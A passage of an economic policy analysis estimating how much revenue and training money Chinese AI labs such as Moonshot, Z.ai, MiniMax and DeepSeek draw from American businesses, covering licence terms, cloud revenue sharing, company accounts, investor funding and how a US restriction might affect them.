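Once a lab publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence, such as the MIT licence that DeepSeek used for R1, any host can sell access to the model without paying the lab anything. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offered R1 on these terms, and by February 2026 Amazon's catalogue included models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The host also earns money from the storage, security and monitoring that customers buy along with the model. Liao concludes that the company that bills customers for usage usually earns the most, wherever the model came from.

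Moonshot's earlier licences gave it little protection against this. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, came with the MIT licence plus one condition. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently, but the condition required no payment (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). In June 2026 Microsoft was selling a later K2 model directly to its cloud customers, and Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.7-Code* (2026) advertised the arrangement as having "no third-party dependencies".

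The K3 licence added a requirement to make a deal. According to the licence text, a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it makes any commercial use of K3 if two things are true:

- The company, or an affiliate, runs a "Model as a Service" business, which means that it gives others access to a model and lets them control the inputs, settings or training data.
- The company and its affiliates together have had revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.

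The $20 million threshold applies to total revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3 or even to AI. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. A host below the threshold can sell K3 without paying.

Several other kinds of business also need no agreement. A company of any size can use K3 internally without one, as long as it doesn't offer the model or its outputs to anyone else. A service that only passes requests on to another host doesn't count as a model service, so OpenRouter is probably exempt. A finished product that uses K3 only within specific features doesn't count either, which probably exempts Harvey's legal software. Moonshot still requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, now "Kimi K3", but it waives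 that rule for companies that get the model from Moonshot itself or from a "certified inference partner".

The licence may also protect the prices Moonshot charges its own customers, because a host that owes Moonshot a share of its sales has less room to undercut it. On the day the weights came out, OpenRouter listed seven providers of K3, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did. But K3 is so large that these hosts may have been unable to run it more cheaply.

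The licence doesn't set a price, so the capture rate depends on each contract. The best available evidence is what Moonshot has asked for.

### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

On 26 August Reuters reported, in a story carried by Euronext, that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3-related services. Such a deal would have been the first big revenue-sharing agreement between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud provider. Moonshot had offered similar terms to other large customers, according to Outlook Business, and had reportedly signed agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. The Chinese company Chinasoft International confirmed that it had such an agreement but didn't disclose the terms.

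The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed on the size of the share, access to data or how to audit token use. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* explains that auditing is delicate because the cloud company would both count the tokens and pay Moonshot according to the count. It also calls 30% aggressive and casts doubt on whether the American government would permit a deal while the Treasury secretary was talking about blacklisting Moonshot.

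No revenue-sharing agreement had become public by early December, but Microsoft now sells Moonshot's newest model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in July that the American host Fireworks was supplying K3 to customers of Microsoft's cloud. On 5 November Microsoft (2026) added K3.1 Pro to its own catalogue. Five days later it announced a second version, for which Fireworks supplies the inference and Microsoft handles deployment and governance.

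Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention any payment to Moonshot. If K3.1 Pro has the same licence as K3, Microsoft would need an agreement to sell it, so there probably is one. Microsoft's prices are weaker evidence of a payment. They are exactly 15% higher than the Moonshot prices given in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026): $2.30 instead of $2 per million input tokens, $0.23 instead of $0.20 for cached input, and $11.50 instead of $10 for output. The markup could help to cover a payment to Moonshot, but it could equally be what Microsoft thinks customers will pay for the convenience.

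If Microsoft did agree to pay 30%, Moonshot would receive $3.45 for every million output tokens Microsoft sold, compared with $10 when Moonshot sold them itself. But Microsoft would pay for the inference. If inference costs half of revenue, Moonshot keeps $5 from its own sale, so a sale through Microsoft is worth about 70% as much to its training budget. Moonshot would also keep its own chips free for other work.

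Databricks, an American data and AI company, also sells Kimi models. Its terms forbid customers to use them "to build, train, distill, develop, or improve" any product that competes with Kimi. Databricks would have little reason of its own to protect Moonshot from competition, so it has probably signed a contract with Moonshot too, though the customer terms don't list what it pays.

### Running the weights in-house

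A business that downloads the weights and runs them for its own staff pays the lab nothing, so the capture rate is again zero. The K3 licence didn't change this. The business still spends money on chips, electricity and engineers, or on renting machines from a cloud provider.

Few businesses can run the largest models themselves. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and analysts expect few users to run it on their own hardware because of the cost. Smaller models, including many versions of Qwen, are much easier to run. Being able to run K3 in-house also limits what Moonshot can charge hosts. If Moonshot's share made hosted K3 too expensive, a large company could rent machines from the same cloud provider, run K3 itself and owe Moonshot nothing.

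### Where $1 million goes

The table shows where $1 million of American spending on a Chinese model goes by each route. It assumes that a host with a contract pays the lab 30%, the most that Moonshot is known to have asked of the big clouds, and that a lab spends half of its API revenue on inference. The mix in the last row is also an assumption.

| Route | Capture rate | Lab receives | American hosts and other suppliers keep | Lab has left after inference |
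|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own API or subscription | 100% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| American host, permissive licence | 0% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| American host with a contract | 30% | $300,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Weights run in-house | 0% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Assumed mix | 27.5% | $275,000 | $725,000 | $175,000 |

In the mix, businesses spend $200,000 with labs directly, $400,000 with hosts that owe the lab nothing, $250,000 with hosts that have a contract with the lab, and $150,000 on running the weights themselves. No survey has measured the real proportions. The mix follows Liao in assuming that most American businesses avoid buying directly from China. The share for hosts with contracts is fairly small because Moonshot introduced its requirement only in July.

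The labs receive $275,000, with $200,000 from direct sales and $75,000 from contracts with hosts. After paying for inference, they have $175,000 to spend on training and everything else. If their margins were as good as DeepSeek's, they would have about $241,000. American hosts keep $575,000, and businesses that run the weights themselves spend the remaining $150,000 on chips, power and cloud machines.

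The capture rate would vary considerably between labs. A lab would receive only the $200,000 from direct sales if no host had a contract with it, as is likely for a lab that publishes everything under a permissive licence, and $395,000 if every host had one. The K3 licence could therefore roughly double what Moonshot earns from a given amount of American spending, provided that hosts accept its terms and customers don't leave for cheaper models.

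Direct sales make up a fifth of spending in this example but 73% of the labs' income. A rule that stopped only direct sales would therefore cut most of that income, even if every customer moved to an American host and kept using the same model. If they all moved to hosts with a contract, though, the labs would recover $60,000 of the $200,000 they had lost. They would also no longer pay to serve those customers, so the money available for training would fall by only $40,000.

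### What labs gain from unpaid use

Labs can benefit from giving their models away because wide use builds a reputation, which can attract paying customers and impress investors. But this works only if people know whose model they are using. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi, a Chinese model, and users had to work that out. A Cursor co-founder later admitted that leaving it out had been "a miss". Pressure from Washington gives American companies one more reason not to disclose that they use a Chinese model.

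The K3 licence waives its display rule for companies that buy from a certified partner instead of running the weights themselves, and this could bring Moonshot some money. A company with a very popular product might use the waiver because it doesn't want "Kimi K3" on its screens while Congress is asking questions. Moonshot would then presumably receive a share of what the company pays the partner.

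Labs also benefit from other people's engineering. They can use vLLM and SGLang, the open-source programs that many hosts use to run models efficiently, for free. When Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced that its AI chips could run the model with both programs, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That gives Chinese customers another way to use K3.1 Pro. But the K3 licence doesn't oblige anyone to share improvements. Harvey can keep everything it learned while training Tenet private, and Moonshot doesn't automatically see the requests that lawyers send to Tenet. A lab therefore misses out on useful training data when a customer uses a host instead of the lab's API, even if the host pays the lab.

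Future customers are the largest potential gain, but also the hardest to turn into income. A lab can't recall weights already downloaded, so it has to charge for the next model, either by requiring contracts, as Moonshot did with K3, or by keeping the weights private. How much it can charge is limited by how much better the new model is than the lab's older models and its rivals' free ones. Three months after K3 came out, Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third below it, although the new model was much better at coding and agent tasks. DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's models were still cheaper.

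Customers can also leave easily. On OpenRouter, they can switch to another lab's model by changing a name in the request. In early 2026 MiniMax's M2.5 was the most used model there, with more than twice the traffic of the next one. By late November the top four models were two from DeepSeek, one from Z.ai and one from Tencent. Companies like Harvey are less likely to leave, because they have spent time and money training their own version of a particular model. But they also have the least need to pay the lab, since they can run that version themselves.

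## How large American sales are in the labs' accounts

In the first half of 2026, gross profit from all customers worldwide equaled about 12% of research spending at Z.ai and about 7% at MiniMax. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, which for these companies is mostly computing. American businesses supplied only a fraction of this profit. But sales have grown so fast since June that the same calculation for August gives much larger percentages.

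### What the two listed labs report

Both companies are listed in Hong Kong, so they have to publish accounts. The table converts Z.ai's figures at 6.72 yuan to the dollar, the rate Mo and Baptista used for the company's revenue in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*. The other figures come from two reports on the companies' results, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) and *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026).

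| January to June 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Share of revenue from API and related business services | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Gross profit | $37 million | $21 million |
| Research spending | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |

A year earlier, Z.ai was mainly a contractor that installed models on customers' own servers. Its API brought in 15% of revenue and earned no gross profit. The API's margin has since risen to 24.6%, because Z.ai raised its prices and cut the cost of serving a token by about 80%. The installation business is shrinking but still has a higher margin. Excluding the API, the company's gross margin works out to about 38%.

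Consumer products, especially the video generator Hailuo AI, brought in 70% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2025. A year later their share was 37%, although their sales had doubled. MiniMax's net loss narrowed by 11%. Excluding share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the value of financial liabilities, the loss more than doubled to $293 million, mainly because research spending rose by 139%.

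### How much comes from American businesses

MiniMax earned $70.8 million, or 60.8% of its revenue, outside mainland China. Barring American businesses from using its models could take away far less than that, because many of its customers outside mainland China don't live in the United States, and many are consumers paying for a video app rather than businesses.

MiniMax's published totals give a closer estimate, with foreign businesses supplying between 24% and 61% of its revenue. Business services brought in $73.9 million worldwide, and customers of every kind in mainland China paid $45.7 million. If all the mainland revenue came from businesses, the remaining $28.2 million of business revenue came from abroad, which is the lower bound. Foreign businesses paid at most $70.8 million, the company's entire foreign revenue.

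If between a fifth and one half of those foreign sales were to Americans, American businesses supplied roughly 5% to 30% of MiniMax's revenue. The upper assumption, one half, is close to American accounts' 47% share of tokens on OpenRouter. The revenue range may be slightly too high, because the business line includes individuals who pay for the API, and 卜 lists them among the reasons for its growth.

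Z.ai's early foreign sales were mostly in Southeast Asia, but its foreign market has since changed. After it released GLM-5.2 in June, demand from abroad rose so much that Z.ai could handle only about 10% of the traffic itself (李 2026, *智谱分析师交流会：年末ARR指引上调25%至30亿美元，云厂商分成收入10月起确认*). Other companies running the open weights handled most of the rest. In late August, Z.ai's board secretary, Xiao Lei, told analysts that the company had started working with Amazon's cloud business on distribution and was in talks with two large cloud providers in Europe and America (龙 2026, *智谱电话会：ARR年底指引24亿美元，坦言落后Anthropic 17个月，API提价101%后调用量仍增40倍*).

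American customers are therefore probably a bigger part of Z.ai's foreign business than they were in 2025. But press reports of its results give no geographic split, so the best available estimate is MiniMax's range of 5% to 30%. Z.ai's figure for the first half of the year is probably near the bottom of that range, because it was so short of chips that it restricted sales of the Coding Plan, its main subscription for programmers, and Americans who wanted GLM-5.2 in June could easily get it from a third-party host.

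American sales are small when the range is applied to the first-half accounts. American businesses would have paid Z.ai $7 million to $43 million. At the API's margin of 24.6%, that is $1.7 million to $10.5 million of gross profit, or 0.5% to 3.3% of Z.ai's research spending. They would have paid MiniMax $6 million to $35 million. At the company's overall margin, that is $1 million to $6.3 million of gross profit, or 0.4% to 2.1% of its research spending.

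MiniMax's overall margin may understate its margin on business services, because its consumer apps could be less profitable. If the apps earned no gross profit, the margin on business services would be 28%, and the top of MiniMax's range would rise to 3.3%. The top of the range could be higher still if MiniMax sells the apps at a loss.

### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot, the lab that Washington has threatened most directly, has not yet published any accounts. Its run-rate revenue, meaning a recent month's sales scaled up to a year, passed $100 million in early March and $300 million in mid-June. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot told investors the figure had passed $1 billion in August, after it released K3, and that it aimed for $2 billion by the end of the year. The growth came from both consumers and businesses, through subscriptions and API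 sales, but Moonshot hasn't said how much came from each.

A prospectus from Moonshot would settle much of this uncertainty. The company filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), so its figures will not be public until later in the process. It may list in the first quarter of 2027. According to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026), investors will probably look less at Kimi's user numbers and rankings than at where its revenue comes from, how much it depends on a few customers, its margins and what it pays for compute.

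DeepSeek's sales are small for such a well-known lab. It took in about 475 million yuan ($71 million) in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report by The Information that 晚点LatePost cites. That was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, so 2025 revenue must have been only about $7 million. DeepSeek has a high API margin, so it keeps much more of each dollar than the listed labs do. Even so, if American businesses supplied 30% of its revenue, the gross profit from them was about $2.5 million a month.

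Spending through OpenRouter provides a rough check on these assumptions. Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot had a combined annual revenue run-rate of about $3.4 billion in August. If American businesses accounted for 5% of that, they would be paying the three labs $170 million a year; at 30%, they would be paying about $1 billion. In the summer, American customers were spending roughly $160 million a year on all Chinese models through OpenRouter, and some of that went to American companies that host the models. For 30% to be right, American businesses would have to pay these three labs several times as much outside OpenRouter as they spend on all Chinese models through it. That is possible, but the lower half of the range is more likely because large American companies tend to avoid buying directly from China.

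### Why last year's share is a poor guide to next year's

Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was 724 million yuan, or about $108 million. By its own measure, it sold about $133 million of model services in August 2026 alone. Its run-rate rose from $250 million at the end of March to about $535 million at the end of June and $1.6 billion at the end of August. MiniMax's revenue was $79 million in 2025, and its run-rate was above $800 million by August 2026.

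The kind of customer also changed. According to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026), businesses accounted for about 80% of MiniMax's run-rate in August, compared with 30% a year earlier. At Z.ai, the API brought in 26.3% of revenue in 2025 and 86.5% in the first half of 2026. In 2025, MiniMax mostly sold video subscriptions and Z.ai mostly installed software in China. An American share of sales calculated from that year's accounts would therefore describe two companies that had little an American business would buy.

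The next table repeats the calculation with the latest monthly sales. For Z.ai and MiniMax, it compares gross profit with average monthly research spending in the first half of the year, which was about $53 million at Z.ai and $49 million at MiniMax. Moonshot's margin and research spending aren't public, so the table uses an assumed margin of 25% and assumed research spending of $50 million a month. It uses the same assumed research spending for DeepSeek.

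| Lab | Monthly sales | Sales to American businesses, at 5% to 30% | Gross margin | Gross profit on those sales | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | $133m | $7m–$40m | 24.6% | $1.6m–$9.8m | 3%–19% |
| MiniMax, August | $67m | $3m–$20m | 17.9% | $0.6m–$3.6m | 1%–7% |
| Moonshot, August | $83m | $4m–$25m | 25% (assumed) | $1.0m–$6.3m | 2%–13% |
| DeepSeek, January–July average | $10m | $0.5m–$3m | 82.9% | $0.4m–$2.5m | 1%–5% |

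Z.ai's exposure is about six times what it was in the first half because its sales grew almost sixfold, while the table holds the assumed American share and research spending constant. Z.ai was probably spending more on research by August, so the percentages are likely somewhat too high.

Run-rate figures also need to be adjusted downwards. Xiao said Z.ai's figure counts orders that managers can already see but accountants will only recognise as revenue later. He said Anthropic's run-rate has been two to four times its recognised revenue, depending on the date. Much of such a gap comes from growth, because a fast-growing company sells more in its latest month than in an average month of the past year. But 晚点LatePost points out that the Chinese labs haven't explained whether their figures count recurring subscriptions or annualise recent sales of all kinds.

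Recent sales of this kind can disappear quickly, because customers who pay by the token can stop at any time. Z.ai recognised 89.6% of its first-half revenue at a point in time, generally when customers used the model. *单月收入9亿，够智谱敬自己一杯了* (魏, 2026) describes Z.ai's income as closely dependent on whether its latest model is among the best open ones. Analysts had expected 1.35 billion yuan of revenue in the first half, about 40% more than Z.ai earned, partly because GLM-5.2 became widely used only in mid-June. If releasing a model two months late can matter that much, a disappointing model could easily cost Z.ai more than an American ban would.

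Margins may grow as well as sales. Xiao said that Z.ai was aiming for a gross margin of 50% or more within 12 to 18 months. In September the company raised its target for run-rate at the end of 2026 from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. If it reached both targets, sold $3 billion of services in 2027, and tripled its research spending to $1.9 billion, American businesses' share of the gross profit would be $75 million to $450 million, or 4% to 24% of research spending. Companies' targets are usually optimistic, but Z.ai's run-rate had already reached $1.8 billion by mid-September.

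Z.ai also expected to start recording a share of cloud companies' revenue from GLM in October. Because the cloud companies pay for the computing, each dollar of that income can fund as much research as four dollars of API sales at a 25% margin.

### Who could replace American customers

MiniMax's revenue in mainland China rose from $8.6 million in the first half of 2025 to $45.7 million a year later. That $37 million increase is more than American businesses are likely to have paid MiniMax in the same period, even at the top of the range. But the increase came while MiniMax still had its American customers. Growth that would have happened anyway makes losing American customers easier to bear, but only sales that a lab makes because they have left would replace the lost revenue.

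A ban would most clearly have little effect on the revenue of a lab with more customers than it can serve, like Moonshot in July. For much of the first half of 2026, Z.ai sold only 500 places a day on its Coding Plan, and when it lifted the limit at the end of July, sales rose more than fifteenfold. If a ban had removed Z.ai's American subscribers in May, other programmers would have taken their places almost immediately, and the company would have lost almost no revenue.

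After raising $5 billion in September, Z.ai told analysts that compute was no longer the main limit on its revenue in the near term. Its managers calculated that 30 billion yuan of computing equipment, with 60% of it used for inference, could bring in 40 billion yuan (about $6 billion) a year if customers kept every machine busy at full price, according to *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元* (吕, 2026). Z.ai would have to more than triple its September run-rate to reach that figure, so it doesn't have a queue of customers ready to replace the Americans. The labs are therefore more vulnerable to a restriction now than they were in the summer, when American officials first threatened one.

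Without customers already waiting, a lab would have to win new ones by selling harder or charging less. Chinese businesses are the obvious replacements for American ones, but they have a reputation for paying too little for software to make up the difference. That reputation is partly deserved. Z.ai wants to do less installation work for Chinese companies and public bodies because every job needs its own engineers and the customers pay slowly. 魏 also names China's price war among the reasons Z.ai's first-half revenue disappointed analysts.

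The accounts suggest the reputation is out of date, at least for AI. Chinese customers paid MiniMax more than five times as much as a year earlier, while its foreign sales roughly tripled. Z.ai says four of China's ten largest internet companies have made GLM their first choice among the world's models, which is surprising because several such companies train their own. It also reported more than 1 billion yuan of industry-specific orders in the month after it released GLM-5.3, with cybersecurity the first field to adopt the model on any scale. But 吕 cautions that orders are not yet revenue. And installation, the business Z.ai is leaving, has had better margins than the API. Chinese businesses may pay less per token than American ones, but they pay enough to support a fast-growing company.

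Z.ai's recent price rises don't show that a lab could make up for lost American sales by charging its other customers more. Z.ai doubled the average price of its API between January and August, while the number of tokens it served rose more than fortyfold. It also raised prices for the Coding Plan, and use still grew fifteenfold in August. But if Z.ai can raise prices without losing customers, it has good reason to do so with or without a ban. Losing American customers would more probably push prices down, because the lab would have spare computing capacity to sell.

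Competition has already lowered some prices, as with Moonshot's cut for K3.1 Pro in October, although customers didn't always benefit. One developer found that the model counted 42,000 tokens after a message that just said hello. Moonshot apologised two days after the release and reset subscribers' allowances, according to 钛媒体's *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题*. MiniMax plans to reduce the cost of running its next model, M3.1, to about a third of M3's cost at launch, then lower its prices to attract more use. Lower prices could win a lab many customers in India, Brazil or Europe, but it would need several of them to match the gross profit it used to make from one American company at the old price.

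Some restrictions would also make it harder for Chinese labs to sell in other countries. If sanctions forbade Amazon to deal with Z.ai, Z.ai would lose its German and Japanese customers on Amazon's cloud as well as its American ones. The German and Japanese customers could still buy directly from Z.ai, but many large companies would be reluctant to. A rule that applied only to American businesses that use Z.ai's models would let Amazon keep selling the models in other countries.

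### The net loss

Suppose a restriction stops 80% of American businesses' payments to a lab, and the lab recovers half of the lost gross profit from other customers. The net loss is then 40% of the figures above. Based on the first-half accounts, that is 0.2% to 1.3% of research spending at Z.ai and 0.1% to 0.8% at MiniMax. At August's pace, it is about 1% to 7% at Z.ai, up to 3% at MiniMax, and 1% to 5% at Moonshot if the guesses about Moonshot's costs are right. In the optimistic scenario for Z.ai in 2027, it is roughly 2% to 10%.

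The assumption that a lab would replace half of its lost American sales is a guess, and the right fraction depends on when the restriction begins. A lab that has a waiting list at that point might replace 90% or more. If it has spare machines and low-priced rivals, it might replace only a quarter, in which case Z.ai's loss at August's pace would be about 2% to 11% of its research spending. The lower end of each range is still more likely, because American customers probably spend most of their money with American hosts.

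These figures hold only if a lab can stop paying for computing it no longer needs, which may not be possible at first because labs often rent machines for a fixed period or buy them outright. If Z.ai had to keep paying, it would lose all of the missing revenue instead of only the gross profit. At the top of the range, with half of the sales replaced, the loss would be $16 million a month at August's pace, or 30% of its research spending. Z.ai could then use some of the idle machines to train models.

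## Investors, parent companies and the state as sources of training money

Investors put at least $19 billion into four Chinese AI startups in 2026. At August's pace, sales to American businesses were earning the four startups roughly $40 million to $270 million a year in gross profit. The startups pay for training mainly with investors' money, so a restriction could hurt them more by worrying investors than by stopping sales.

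### Venture rounds and listings

In May, Moonshot raised more than $2 billion from backers including the food-delivery company Meituan, the state-owned phone company China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). In July it raised another $3.5 billion, more than the $1 billion to $2 billion it had sought, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion. By September the company was seeking another round at a $50 billion valuation and hoped to raise $3 billion more by listing in Hong Kong.

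A lab needs investors even when its sales are growing fast because, as 晚点LatePost points out, the extra use quickly consumes more computing.

Until June 2026, DeepSeek took no outside money and relied on its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the company then raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), more than 100 times its sales in the first seven months of the year. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, which keeps him in control.

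Z.ai raised roughly $560 million and MiniMax roughly $620 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January. In September, Z.ai raised $5 billion, about nine times as much as in its listing. It has also planned to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies, according to Caixin.

| Lab | Money raised in 2026 | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
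| DeepSeek | $7.4 billion in June | $59 billion in June, about $74 billion by September |
| Moonshot | $2 billion in May, $3.5 billion in July | $35 billion in July, $50 billion sought in September |
| Z.ai | $0.56 billion in January, $5 billion in September | $66 billion in early September |
| MiniMax | $0.62 billion in January | $9.6 billion in mid-July |

At the rate Z.ai spent on research in the first half of the year, $5 billion would last almost eight years. The money will probably run out much sooner, because research budgets are growing and the company also buys machines to serve customers. In July, Grace Shao, who writes the newsletter aiproem, called Chinese labs "capital-constrained" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*). That description fits Moonshot and Z.ai less well after the money they have raised since, but it may still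 be true of MiniMax.

### Parent companies and the state

The large technology companies have far more to spend. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ByteDance reportedly planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan (roughly $24 billion) for 2026, more than all four startups raised that year. Tencent's capital spending was about 77 billion yuan in 2024. These budgets also pay for data centres that serve shoppers, gamers and cloud customers, so only part of the money goes to training.

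A parent company can pay for a very large model without money from outside investors. In August, 晚点LatePost reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as Kimi K3 has. If ByteDance decides to train it, the money will come largely from advertising and other businesses that don't depend on American companies using its models.

The Chinese state set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan in January 2025. Two months later, funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan in Z.ai. Some cities also give startups vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these in July 2025.

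So far, private investors seem to have given the startups much more than the state has. Shanghai's vouchers, worth about $90 million, had to cover many companies, and the national fund is only slightly larger than DeepSeek's one funding round. Jiang reported that Liang was the largest backer of that round, despite speculation that the Big Fund, the state's chip investment fund, would lead it. If private investors left, the state could give more through companies it owns, such as China Mobile.

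### Future sales and today's funding

Investors value the labs mostly for sales they haven't made yet. At times in 2026, the stock market valued Z.ai at more than HK$1 trillion ($127.6 billion), according to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). That was about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue. The $50 billion valuation that Moonshot sought in September was 50 times its annualized revenue in August.

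Foreign demand was part of Moonshot's pitch to investors. In June it told them that its API brought in more than 70% of revenue, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*. The article also listed growth in paying users overseas among the reasons to compare Moonshot with early Anthropic. An investor who accepts that comparison expects Moonshot to sell to large companies worldwide, many of them American.

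The economic argument for restriction is strongest when applied to funding from investors. A lab that sells little to American businesses now may still attract investors who expect those sales to be large in five years. If the United States closed that market, those investors would pay less for the lab's shares, and the lab would have less money to train its next model.

A present-value calculation shows how large the effect could be. Investors prefer money now to money later, so they discount future profit. If they want to earn 20% a year, they will pay $1 today for $1.20 next year, or for $1.44 the year after. In general,

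present value = profit in year n ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

where r is the return they want. Suppose they expect a lab to make no profit for four years and then $10 billion every year. With r at 20%, adding up the present values of all those profits gives $24.1 billion. If the lab sells new shares that make up a tenth of the company, it raises $2.41 billion.

Suppose a restriction costs the lab 40% of its American profit, the same net loss as in the estimates for current sales. The effect depends on how much of its future profit investors expected from American businesses.

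| American share of future profit | Fall in total profit | Value of the lab | Money raised by selling a tenth | Loss of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $24.1 billion | $2.41 billion | $0 |
| 5% | 2% | $23.6 billion | $2.36 billion | $48 million |
| 15% | 6% | $22.7 billion | $2.27 billion | $145 million |
| 30% | 12% | $21.2 billion | $2.12 billion | $289 million |
| 50% | 20% | $19.3 billion | $1.93 billion | $482 million |

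In the example, the restriction would reduce what Moonshot raises from investors by much more than it would reduce its annual gross profit. With an American share of 5% to 30%, a single sale of shares would bring in $48 million to $289 million less. On the same assumptions about the restriction, and at August's pace of sales, Moonshot would lose about $5 million to $30 million of gross profit a year.

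The effect could be larger still, because profit is what remains after the cost of training. Suppose the lab earns $20 billion in gross profit and spends $10 billion on training and other fixed costs, which leaves its $10 billion of profit. If American businesses provide 30% of the gross profit, or $6 billion, the restriction takes away $2.4 billion of that a year. The lab's profit and value then both fall by 24% unless it spends less on training.

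But a lab can make up for a lower valuation by selling a larger share of itself. The lab in the 30% row could still raise $2.41 billion by selling 11.4% instead of 10%. Its founder would own slightly less of the company, which a founder who badly wants to build the next model would probably accept. Funding falls only if the founder won't sell more shares or investors won't buy them, and in July investors offered Moonshot more than it had asked for.

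Anyone who bought shares in a Chinese lab in late 2026 knew that American officials had considered restrictions, and presumably paid less because of it. If buyers already thought a ban was 50% likely, an actual ban would reduce the share price by only about half of the amounts above, because the threat would already have caused the other half of the drop.

### How to read a share price

Z.ai and MiniMax are the only startups in the table with listed shares, so their prices are the best available record of what investors think. Researchers usually examine such prices with an event study, which compares a share's return after some news with the return it would probably have had anyway:

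abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and β is how much the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Researchers estimate both from the months before the event. They treat the part of the return that the market doesn't explain as the effect of the news.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports raw returns around the release of Kimi K3, without subtracting the market's effect. Between the closes on 15 and 17 July, Z.ai's shares fell by 35.1%, MiniMax's by 17.1%, and an index of technology shares worldwide by 4.4%. Suppose both shares usually move twice as much as the index, and α, the return expected when the index is flat, is zero. The market then accounts for a fall of 8.8%, and the abnormal returns are −26.3% for Z.ai and −8.3% for MiniMax.

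The method works badly for shares that often move sharply for no obvious reason, as both of these do. On 26 June both fell by more than 10% during the day, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股震荡下挫，智谱、MINIMAX-W均跌超10%* (2026). 每日经济新闻 also reported that Z.ai fell by 9.3% and MiniMax by 5.0% on the morning of 14 July, two days before K3 appeared. If unexplained daily moves are typically about 7%, a researcher can be confident only about effects of roughly 14% or more.

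The effect of a restriction would probably be smaller than that. Suppose a ban would cut Z.ai's value by 12%, as in the 30% row above, and a news report raises investors' estimate of the probability of a ban by 20 percentage points. The shares should then fall by 2.4%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary trading. An event study could therefore detect a disastrous loss for Z.ai, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

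### The June limits on Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The following Monday, Z.ai's shares rose as much as 48% before losing some of the gain, and MiniMax's rose 7.4%, Quartz reported.

This limit applied to American models rather than Chinese ones, but it is relevant because it changed which customers Chinese labs could hope to win. The size of the rise suggests that investors care a great deal about that. Most of the new customers, however, would have been outside the United States, and Chinese labs could still sell to them under a restriction on American businesses.

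Other news could explain much of the rise. Z.ai announced that it would release GLM-5.2 openly that week. JPMorgan raised its target price for Z.ai's shares from HK$950 to HK$1,400 but became less positive about MiniMax, and Bank of America began recommending both companies. Z.ai's shares may also have been recovering from an earlier fall, since Caixin reported on the Friday that both companies' shares had nearly halved in two weeks. The lock-ups that temporarily barred early shareholders from selling were nearing their end.

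### Kimi K3 and the July reports of a ban

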